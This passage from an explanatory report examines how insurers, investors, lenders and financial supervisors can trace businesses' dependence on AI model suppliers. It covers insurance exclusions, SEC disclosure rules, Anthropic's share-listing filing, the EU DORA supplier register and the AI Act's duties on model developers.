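Developers' indemnities fill only part of the gap because they mainly protect business customers against intellectual property claims. According to CSIS, they do not cover death or injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks or regulators' fines, so they would not help with the builder's claim or the patient's death.

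Developers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability to customers. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and a single faulty update could affect thousands of its customers. Unlimited liability would expose it to the same correlated losses that insurers are trying to avoid.

Insurers may now leave the same losses with the deployer. Trout and colleagues recommend that deployers' policies exclude losses from failures of the underlying foundation model, such as outages, defects and invented answers, until insurers can manage the accumulation of losses across policies. A deployer with such a policy could recover little from its insurer or the developer for a fault it could not inspect or prevent.

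This exclusion would also be hard to apply. The false sentence about the builder could have come from the base model, the hosting service's fine-tuning or the vendor's instructions, and only the first is clearly a failure of the foundation model. Trout and colleagues accept that the source is often impossible to identify without proper logs, and that the exclusion would then move the uncertainty from the contract to the claim.

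### Shared incident data and independent verification

CSIS argues that the main obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, for what purpose, or whether the controls they describe exist. Besides a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, it makes three proposals:

- a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots report safety problems;
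- a working group of state and federal officials to examine the AI exclusions before their wording becomes standard;
- government licences for independent organisations that would verify companies' AI systems against auditable standards.

Trout and colleagues want a similar database, compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, and a shared record of insurers' claims. Their own analysis shows why better data would help. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. But the index combines real harm with blocked misuse and lawsuits, and has only three yearly values. They treat the fall as a rough indication.

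Medicine has an encouraging precedent. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential claims and used them to develop safer practice. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training must have contributed too.

AI insurers have more reason to keep their data private. In a new market, an insurer with claims records its rivals lack can price risks they cannot. Trout and colleagues also argue that AI changes too quickly for past losses to predict future ones, which weakens the case for using a database to set prices. A database would be more useful for showing how systems fail. But a hospital that reported the scribe's error could probably name only the vendor. Fifty reports about twelve vendors would look unrelated, even if all twelve used the same base model.

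By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance services, and few if any have national accreditation, so their quality probably varies. Licensing would help with that, but a verifier may still be lenient with the company that pays it. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have the right incentives because they bear the losses. This is less true of AIUC, which sells the certification and acts for other insurers, whose capital pays the claims.

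A stronger objection is that cyber insurance grew for about 20 years without independent verification on this scale, as CSIS acknowledges, so an AI market could presumably do the same. But cyber insurers could rely on outside scans, which don't detect the models behind vendors' products, and inspecting the bank wouldn't reveal them either. To verify the complaints tool, an inspector would need access to the hosting service and prompt notice whenever the service changed the model, and the bank has no contract that lets it demand either.

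## What investors and lenders learn from company filings

The bank cannot make the hosting service open its records, but US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish some facts about their suppliers and customers. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its filings give exact figures for some of its dependencies, but include many of the businesses that depend on Anthropic only in totals.

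### The rules that apply

A listed company sends the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an annual report on Form 10-K. A company offering shares for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The SEC has no rule that asks specifically which AI models a company uses, but five general rules can bring a model supplier or a large customer into these documents:

| Rule | What triggers it | What the reader gets |
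|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K) | Something that makes the shares materially riskier | Prose, often without figures |
| Material contracts (Item 601) | The business depends substantially on a contract | The contract, possibly with redactions |
| Cash requirements (Item 303) | Material obligations to pay | The type of obligation and its timing |
| Major customers (Topic 280 of the US accounting standards) | One customer brings in 10% or more of revenue | The amount, but not necessarily the name |
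| Concentrations (Topic 275) | Losing a customer or supplier could cause severe disruption | The general nature of the risk |

Topics 280 and 275 treat customers and suppliers differently. A company that earns at least 10% of its revenue from one customer has to report the amount, however secure the relationship. It has to report reliance on one supplier only if the reliance exists at the date of the accounts, the reliance exposes the company to a severe impact within about a year, and the event that would cause the impact is at least reasonably possible. "Severe" means worse than material but short of catastrophic. Topic 275 always treats the loss of a customer as reasonably possible, but doesn't assume this for suppliers.

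Suppose the vendor of the bank's complaints tool were a listed company with revenue of $200 million. If one bank paid it $20 million, the vendor would have to report that. Products that depend on the hosted model might bring in $160 million, while the vendor pays the hosting service only $9 million. If its managers believed they could switch to another model within a few weeks, they could reasonably conclude that they had nothing to report under Topic 275. An investor would not learn whether anyone had tried the switch.

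The difference is reasonable because losing a customer removes a known amount of revenue, whereas the cost of losing a supplier depends on the alternatives and can't be reduced to a simple percentage. But managers make the judgement, and they may never have tested those alternatives. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models makes it harder to argue that losing a supplier is not reasonably possible.

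The material-contracts rule doesn't reliably fill this gap. If a vendor buys access on the developer's standard terms, investors learn little from the filed contract that they couldn't read on the developer's website. In a large corporate group, a dependence that could destroy one product may also be too small to matter to the group as a whole.

### Customers and clouds in Anthropic's filing

Before Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October, outsiders lacked audited earnings and figures on its largest customers, as an analyst noted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, so its customers have no equivalent document.

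Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together accounted for about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's profile that uses the amended filing of 2 November, puts the share of revenue from customers outside the top five at 79% in the third quarter. The top five's share therefore fell from roughly 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter.

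Anthropic did not name these customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports a widespread belief that the two largest are SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX owns Cursor and Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, coding tools that have offered Claude to their users. If the belief is right, each of these two customers represents many businesses that rely on Claude through a vendor. An insurer estimating accumulation would want to know how many, which the revenue figure does not show.

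The cloud platforms handle even more of Anthropic's business. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that the platforms' share rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. A company can buy access to Claude through its existing cloud account. The platform bills the company, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

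These sales don't make the platforms major customers under the 10% rule, because Anthropic contracts directly with the buyers and records the full price as its own revenue. OpenAI has told investors that this accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replies that it follows established practice. The accounting also affects disclosure. Amazon and Google together handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so if Anthropic had treated them as wholesale buyers, at least one would have passed the 10% threshold and Anthropic would have had to report the amount.

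Investors also have difficulty working out what the platforms charge. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, while its sales through the three clouds were about $7.8 billion. If the clouds had received the whole increase, they would have kept at least 35 cents of each dollar. But Anthropic's channel partners include other companies, so investors cannot calculate the clouds' share from these totals.

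The platforms know much more than shareholders, who see only the totals. Anthropic warns in the filing that the platforms, which also compete with it, have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed.

Anthropic estimated that customers it had found breaking its usage policy or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Over the first nine months of 2026, that comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. API relays that resell Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it would presumably count as violators, so the figure may include sales to them. But the estimate combines them with every other kind of violator and omits those Anthropic did not find, so it is a poor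 measure of the size of the relay market. Investors can still infer from it that stricter enforcement would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

### Suppliers, and what their own filings add

Anthropic gives much more detail about the companies that supply its computing power. Alba and colleagues report that, whether or not it uses the capacity, Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It also has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. By the November amendment, its commitments of all kinds totalled about $895.4 billion.

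Anthropic's filing gives exact figures for its fixed obligations to suppliers but much vaguer information about the customers whose payments will cover them. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of these obligations within twelve months. At the end of September, its customers had contractually committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue, because most pay according to use and many can leave at any time. Being able to leave is good for deployers but worrying for lenders. The immediate danger is reduced by the $131.8 billion Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments at that date, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

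An investor still cannot calculate how much of Claude's service would stop if one cloud failed. Spending commitments are a poor guide because they cover both training new models and answering customers' requests. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", but investors cannot tell from this how many requests it could move on the day of an outage.

Other companies' filings supply some of the missing details. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, found that Google and Amazon, Anthropic's two largest suppliers by deal size, reported those deals only within larger totals. Its smaller suppliers gave more detail. SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a twenty-year lease of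 about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. A contract too small for Google to report separately can be a large part of a smaller supplier's business, so an investor researching Anthropic may learn more from the smaller company's filings.

The same rules apply to companies that build on others' models, such as the design-software company Figma. Its registration statement, made public in July 2025, disclosed a commitment to spend at least $545 million with Amazon Web Services over five years. Two months earlier, Figma had launched Figma Make, a tool that ran on Claude. The filing gave a figure for the Amazon contract because the contract set a minimum. A software company that pays per model call has no future commitment to report, even if its main product would stop working without those calls.

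An open-weight model can be even harder to detect in company filings. A vendor that downloads and fine-tunes one may pay the developer nothing, so its accounts show only the computing costs. Topic 275 covers reliance on licences and other rights, but only if managers judge that losing them could have a severe effect.

### What annual reports say about AI

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports (Form 10-K) from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many of their warnings were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risks.

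The Conference Board, a business research group, studied only S&P 500 companies and found that 72% disclosed a material AI risk in their 2025 reports, up from 12% in 2023. Large companies probably use more AI and employ more lawyers, so the higher figure is unsurprising. Both studies mainly measure how many companies mention AI risk. A company counts if it warns that it "may rely on third-party AI", even though the same warning would be equally true of its competitors.

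A poll by the automation company Zapier suggests that many companies depend heavily on their main AI vendor. Of 500 US executives, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if that vendor switched off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Zapier has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that connects companies to many vendors, and executives may overestimate the effect. Even if only half of that 47% were right, many companies would meet the severity condition in Topic 275.

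On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted, with some dissent, to recommend more consistent reporting on AI. Companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report on its material uses inside the business and in products for consumers (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They would not have to name their model suppliers, so a company could follow all three recommendations and investors still couldn't tell whether it shared a base model with its competitors.

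The recommendation does not bind the SEC. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, responded that investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules". Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* took this to mean that guidance was not likely soon. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) also doubted that the SEC would act, but suggested that companies could use the recommendation as a guide to good practice.

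### What a lender can ask for

Private lenders and investors can require information as a condition of funding, without waiting for a rule to mandate it. A lender to the complaints tool's vendor could start by asking for a year of invoices from every company that hosts or supplies a model, or forwards requests to one. The invoices would reveal the API relay, which the vendor's staff might forget to list in a questionnaire. The lender could then match each supplier to the products and revenue that depend on it, read the notice periods in the contracts, and watch the vendor run for a day without its main model.

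The loan agreement can keep this information up to date. A covenant is a promise that the borrower makes for the life of the loan, and three kinds would help here:

- an information covenant, under which the vendor reports any change of base model, hosting service or relay within, say, ten days;
- a covenant to keep a second model ready and to test it every quarter on real letters;
- a duty to pass on any notice that a supplier intends to end or restrict its service.

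A limit on the share of a vendor's spending that goes to one supplier would be less useful, because the vendor could meet it by sending routine work to a second model while its main product still depended entirely on the first.

Covenants also have limits. The vendor can't report what it doesn't know, including which model the relay calls. If the vendor breaks a covenant because its supplier has failed, the lender gains the right to demand repayment when the vendor is least able to repay. In practice, the lender's protection comes from the early warning and the tested fallback.

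Public shareholders have much less bargaining power than lenders. At Anthropic, they cannot outvote the founders on most matters, because the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes.

### Portfolios that share a supplier

A lender that checks each borrower carefully can still miss a risk they share. Suppose it lends $10 million each to 20 AI application companies in law, medicine, accounting and other fields, so the portfolio looks diversified. If each borrower independently had a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, five or more would default in the same year less than once in 20,000 years. But if 15 of them use the same developer's models, and a third of those would default if they lost access, that developer could cause five defaults by cutting them off, putting $50 million at risk.

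The developer can do this damage without withdrawing anything, by competing with its customers. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook could switch suppliers, but a lender with several legal-software companies on its books would want to know how many of them were buying models from a company that now competes with them.

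A sudden price rise seems less likely at the moment. Anthropic cut its Claude Opus prices by 20% in September, after a much larger cut by OpenAI in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Cheaper models help application companies, but they also help those companies' rivals and reduce the revenue model developers need to meet their commitments.

Shareholders can have the same problem without holding any small companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. A fund that owns shares in all three is exposed to demand for Claude in several ways at once. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, with share prices falling, debts becoming harder to repay and promised revenue failing to arrive.

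Alba and colleagues report that critics have accused Anthropic of "circular deals", in which the same companies put cash into it and take cash out. Trouble with this financing could also affect deployers, whose supply chain runs through the same companies. A cloud platform in financial trouble might cut investment in the servers a developer has booked, and the deployers who rely on that developer would have no reason to read the platform's bond documents.

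### The case against requiring more

One objection is that longer filings tell investors less. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, counted 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that such lists are common in share offerings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but adds that the parts that matter still need close attention. Companies have a legal reason to write this way, because a published warning helps them answer shareholders who later claim they were misled. The SEC already discourages risk factors that could apply to any company, and requires a summary of no more than two pages when the section exceeds 15 pages. Another general duty to discuss AI would probably produce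 more boilerplate. The most useful facts about Anthropic's dependencies are amounts and percentages, so requiring one specific figure might tell investors more.

Companies also have reasons not to name the models they build on. A vendor that names its base model tells competitors how it built its product, and may attract the kind of congressional inquiry that Cursor and Airbnb faced. Existing rules let companies redact immaterial terms that they treat as confidential, and report a large customer without naming it. A supplier rule could work the same way, but investors could not then total their exposure to each supplier across a portfolio. They would learn that ten companies each depended heavily on one developer, but not whether it was the same one.

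The cost depends on how far down the chain the duty extends. Defence contractors found it expensive to trace every indirect use of Claude, and few investors would need that much detail. A narrower rule could copy the rule for customers by requiring a company to name any model supplier on which more than 10% of its revenue depends. Managers would have to estimate that share, since a product might keep selling for a while with a worse model. Auditors would find the estimate harder to check than a customer's invoices. Most companies could at least use their own accounts to identify the suppliers they pay directly. For the complaints tool, that list would include the hosting service and the relay, but it might not include the developer of either model.

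## The EU register of technology suppliers to financial firms

A company's accounts show which suppliers it pays, but rarely who supplies those suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) and, for the most important services, to list subcontractors too. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and insurers would like to do the same for their own clients. The register is the fullest working example of reporting down a supply chain, but it has no field for an AI model.

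### What a firm records

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the register's format and lists 21 kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. The register has 15 tables, including one for the firm's ICT contracts, one for its suppliers, and one for the business functions that the services support. Four keys connect the tables: the contract's reference number, the identifiers of the firm and the supplier, a code for the business function, and a code for the type of service. A supervisor can look up a supplier, find the contracts it helps to fulfil, and use those to find the functions that might stop if the supplier failed.

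The register identifies suppliers by their legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. Names are less reliable because one bank may write "AWS" and another "Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL". A supplier established in the EU can use its European business-register number instead, but an American model developer would need an LEI. The register also records a code for each supplier's ultimate parent, so supervisors can group subsidiaries.

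The supply-chain table gives every supplier a rank. A company that contracts with the bank has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's row also identifies the company that receives its service.

The bank has to record every direct supplier, however minor. It has to record a subcontractor only if a disruption there would impair the security or continuity of a service that supports a critical or important function. However, if it buys a service through a company in its own group, it must always record at least the first outside supplier. Limiting which subcontractors must be recorded keeps the register manageable, but it leaves the bank a lot of discretion, because the bank decides which functions are critical or important. DORA defines these as functions whose failure would materially harm a firm's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. Handling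 complaints is often a legal duty, so a bank could reasonably decide either that it is critical or important or that it isn't.

The register is most informative about what would stop if a supplier failed. The bank enters how quickly it aims to restore each function. For critical functions, it also rates how heavily they rely on the service and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The only information the register holds on testing is the date of the last audit by the bank or on its behalf, and a supplier's own certificate doesn't count as one. The register has no field for a model's name or version. None of its 19 service types is specific to AI, so the complaints tool would normally be listed as "software as a service", like an online payroll system.

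### An AI service, row by row

Take a simpler complaints tool than the bank's own. Its vendor rents a commercial model from a cloud platform, which has a contract with the model's developer. If the bank treats complaints handling as critical, the supply-chain table could look like this, with names in place of identifiers:

| Contract | Type of service | Supplier | Rank | Who receives its service |
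|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-118 | Software as a service | Vendor | 1 | – |
| C-118 | Software as a service | Cloud platform | 2 | Vendor |
| C-118 | Software as a service | Model developer | 3 | Cloud platform |

All three rows have the same service type because the instructions apply one type to the whole chain. A supervisor who didn't recognise the developer's name could not tell from this table whether that company supplied a model or sent text messages.

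Even here, the third row might be missing, because if the cloud platform runs the model on its own servers, the bank might decide that trouble at the developer would not interrupt the service. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models suggests that this would be a mistake, since an order against a developer can remove a model from every platform. If the vendor instead had direct contracts with both the cloud platform and the developer, both would have rank 2.

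The bank's own complaints tool, with its retrained open-weight model and its API relay, fits the register less well:

| Party | Complaints handling is critical | Complaints handling is not critical |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Rank 1 | Rank 1 |
| Hosting service that fine-tuned the model | Rank 2 | May be left out |
| Cloud platform under the hosting service | Rank 3 | May be left out |
| Developer of the open-weight base model | Probably no row | No row |
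| API relay used as a fallback | Rank 2, if the vendor mentions it | May be left out |
| Developer or reseller behind the relay | Rank 3, if the relay identifies it | May be left out |

The register covers contracts for services, so it omits the base model's developer, from whom the hosting service has only a licence. The hosting service could replace the base model with another open-weight one without changing any entry in the register. Similarly, a vendor that installed the free software LiteLLM without a support contract would have no supplier to report for it.

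The relay should appear in the register if complaints handling is critical. It processes customers' letters, so a breach there would impair the security of the service even while the main route worked. But a vendor that thinks only about continuity might consider a fallback dispensable and not mention it. Individuals ran most of the relays in the CISPA audit. The form could accommodate even relays like these, because a person acting in a business capacity can be identified by a passport or tax number, but few of those operators seem likely to supply one.

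The bank could fix part of this itself by adding columns for the base model, its version and the date of the last change, since the regulation lets firms add information that helps them manage risk. It would still have to get these details from the vendor, and supervisors could compare the columns across firms only if they all used the same format.

### How supervisors identify critical suppliers

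The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Each firm sends its register to its national authority, which passes it on to the ESAs. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, the data have to describe the position on 31 December of the previous year.
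2. The ESAs match suppliers across registers by their identifiers.
3. They assess each supplier on four criteria, which the law firm Morgan Lewis outlines in *DORA* (2025). These concern how far a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the affected firms are, how much those firms' critical functions rely on the supplier, and how hard it would be to replace.
4. They publish the names of the suppliers they designate as critical.

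The matching can reveal a connection that insurers usually miss. Suppose 40 banks buy complaints tools from 40 different vendors, all of which use the same hosting service. The hosting service's identifier would appear 40 times at rank 2 in the registers if every bank treated complaints handling as critical and every vendor named it.

On 18 November 2025 the ESAs published their first list, of 19 suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with data from the registers. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reports that it also includes IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. The ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how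 they set up joint examination teams and drafted an oversight plan for 2026.

A year later the list still had no company that mainly develops AI models, as CNA reported in *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* on 2 December 2026. Google and Amazon develop models too, but they are on the list because of their cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, although banks can use their models through cloud providers that are. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date. A supplier can apply to join the list rather than wait for the ESAs to add it, as PayTechLaw notes in *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

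The absence of these developers from the register is weak evidence about how much European finance depends on them. A developer whose model reaches banks through a vendor and a cloud provider is at rank 3, where banks can most easily overlook it, and the developer of an open-weight model may not be listed. The registers therefore probably understate dependence on model developers more than dependence on cloud providers.

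Overseeing cloud platforms only partly solves this, because the supervisors can question a platform about the models it resells but cannot question a developer in the same way about a change to its model until they designate that developer. In July 2026 the ESAs published a statement on how financial firms should manage ICT risks from the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on developers, though they can expect their financial customers to ask more about security and subcontracting.

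### How good the data are

Before the first official filing, the European Supervisory Authorities ran a trial. The submissions covered more than 25,000 contracts and about 10,000 suppliers, according to the consultancy EY. Only 6.5% of the submissions passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the others failed five or fewer. Firms classed 80% of their reported functions as critical, which probably overstates the true share because many firms had entered their critical functions first.

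The official round in 2025 also began badly. In April, EBA's *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) described errors, many of them small technical faults, that often meant firms had to resubmit their data. In *DORA Register of Information* (2025), AFME, a lobby group for large banks, complained that national authorities had used different deadlines, file formats and interpretations of the same rules. Some mistakes were only in capitalisation, and the error messages didn't explain them. AFME has an interest in lighter reporting, but the ESAs' own slides support its account of a difficult start.

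AFME's complaint about identifiers matters more for tracing supply chains. A bank has to report its suppliers' LEIs, but the law does not generally require suppliers to have one, and a company outside the EU has no alternative identifier. AFME asked supervisors to treat a missing LEI as a fault to correct later. Luxembourg's supervisor, the CSSF, was already doing so. Its *Guidance for interpretation and resolution of ESA error messages* (2025) explains that filings with technical errors were rejected, while identifier problems led only to a warning. This was sensible for a first filing, but it let in records that supervisors might not be able to match. Small AI companies from outside Europe are among the suppliers most likely to lack an LEI.

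Filing has become somewhat easier. For the 2026 round, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* promised clearer messages that would show several errors at once. In Luxembourg, though, EY's *DORA Register of Information quality checks do not stop at submission* reported that compiling the data was still exposing gaps and inconsistencies. EY sells help with the register, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties.

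Automatic checks can detect a badly formatted date or an invalid code, but not a subcontractor that nobody entered, so a register that omits the relay could pass all 116 checks. Supervisors could catch such omissions by comparing the registers of firms that use the same vendor. If nine banks list a hosting service behind the vendor and the tenth doesn't, the tenth has probably missed it. But the comparison wouldn't reveal the relay if the vendor had told none of the ten about it.

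The data also lag behind new AI models. Registers filed in spring 2026 described contracts at the end of 2025, before Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, was available. A firm has to keep its register up to date throughout the year, so a supervisor that needs newer information can ask for it.

### Exit plans

For each service that supports a critical function, the register records whether the firm has an exit plan, how much notice each side must give to end the contract, and whether the firm has identified another supplier. The exit-plan field takes only yes or no, although Article 28 of DORA requires firms to document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The plans must set out how the firm would move the service and its data elsewhere without disrupting its business. Under Article 30, the contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier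 keeps the service running.

An AI product's vendor may be unable to provide that transition if its own suppliers have not made a matching promise. The register also has no field for a prospective supplier's subcontractors, so the bank could truthfully name a rival vendor as its alternative even if both vendors' tools ran on the same model.

An exit plan may take months to carry out, so it doesn't help a bank through a short outage. CNA reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 lasted 24 hours and that a Google Cloud outage in October disrupted several European firms for hours. Both suppliers were already under direct EU oversight. For an outage that short, a bank needs a fallback that is already connected, and the register does not show whether the bank has tested one.

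### The UK regime and international monitoring

The UK also oversees critical suppliers directly, but the Treasury decides which ones to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists four companies, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. As in the EU, none is mainly a model developer.

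In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, as Morrison Foerster recounts in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of these, the Treasury has so far designated only cloud providers, though the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* allows for further designations. The British rules require a designated company to manage risks in its own supply chain. A designated cloud platform that resells a developer's model would therefore have to consider what happens if the developer fails, even if no bank had listed that developer.

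EU and UK financial regulators agreed in January 2026 to exchange incident reports, risk analyses and oversight plans, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. Most of the agreement applies only to suppliers that both sides have designated. All four corporate groups on the UK list are also on the EU list, so the agreement can cover each of them.

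In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, examined how to monitor dependence on AI. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked common definitions and comparable data. It suggested indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are, but it cannot require firms to report them. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) covers research published by the European Central Bank in November 2026, which again recommended better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

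### What insurers could obtain

DORA does not require hospitals, factories or most software companies to file a register, so supervisors have no totals to share for an insurer's clients outside finance. The insurer can use the public list of 19 critical suppliers, many of which also serve other industries, but the list doesn't show how many of the insurer's clients depend on each supplier.

Supervisors hold relevant data on clients in finance, but Article 55 of DORA binds them to professional secrecy and forbids them to disclose confidential information unless EU or national law allows it. An insurer files its own register too, but this gives it no right to see a client's.

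Anonymous totals would be easier to justify, and supervisors already publish some for incidents. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* explains that the ESAs must publish an anonymised, aggregated overview each year. The first covered 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* adds that about 29% began with failures at outside suppliers. That is roughly one supplier-caused incident a year for every 19 firms.

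An insurer could use this figure as a rough check on how often suppliers' failures cause serious trouble, but not to estimate accumulation, because the average would be the same whether a hundred reports described a hundred separate failures or one failure that hit a hundred firms. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the ESAs expect to analyse the registers together with the incident reports, which could distinguish the two cases. DORA doesn't require the ESAs to publish the result, but a table showing how many firms each large failure affected would be useful to insurers and need not identify anyone.

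Totals from the registers would give an insurer only a rough idea of how many of its clients share a supplier. Suppose the ESAs published that 30% of EU banks relied on one supplier for a critical function, and an insurer covered 100 banks. If its clients were a random sample, between about 21 and 39 of them would probably use that supplier. But an insurer's clients are often of similar size or from the same few countries, so the true number could be 10 or 60. More detailed totals would narrow the range but could breach confidentiality. For example, if a country had only four large banks, publishing that 75% of them used a supplier would nearly identify the three that did.

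The insurer's own clients are a better source. The secrecy rule binds supervisors but does not stop a bank from sharing its own register, although the bank's contracts with suppliers may restrict what it can disclose. The insurer could ask each bank for its supply-chain table and list of critical functions, then match suppliers by their identifiers, as the ESAs do. Banks would have good reason to hesitate, because a stolen collection of registers would show an attacker which suppliers to target. An independent company could do the matching instead and tell the insurer only how many clients shared each supplier.

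Clients outside finance would have to build a register from scratch, and few could manage the 15 tables that large banks found difficult. An insurer could ask for a much shorter version covering only the AI products whose failure would stop important work. It would need one row per known supplier, with the supplier's rank in the supply chain, the company that receives its service, and the business function at risk. It should also record the base model, its version, and who last modified it, which DORA leaves out. The client could fill in those columns only if every supplier in the chain had passed the information on.

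## What the EU AI Act makes developers tell companies downstream

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges some suppliers to pass information about their models to companies downstream. Part of the Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The models behind well-known chatbots far exceed that threshold.

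### What developers must supply

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main rule. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file for the authorities, inform companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The information for companies downstream has to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

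| What the developer must supply | How it could help someone assessing risk |
|---|---|
| The tasks the model is for, and the types of AI system it suits | Shows whether a product uses the model as its developer intended |
| Acceptable use policies | Shows which uses could lead the developer to cut off access |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Helps to tell official sources from unofficial ones |
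| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Shows what else could fail |
| Versions of related software | Helps to check for known security flaws |
| Architecture and number of parameters (weights) | Gives a rough check on a model's identity |
| Types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Shows whether long documents will fit |
| Licence | Shows which terms carry over to a modified model |
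| Tools, infrastructure and instructions needed for integration | Shows what a replacement would require |
| Type, origin and preparation of the data for training, testing and validation | Points to possible biases and copyright disputes |

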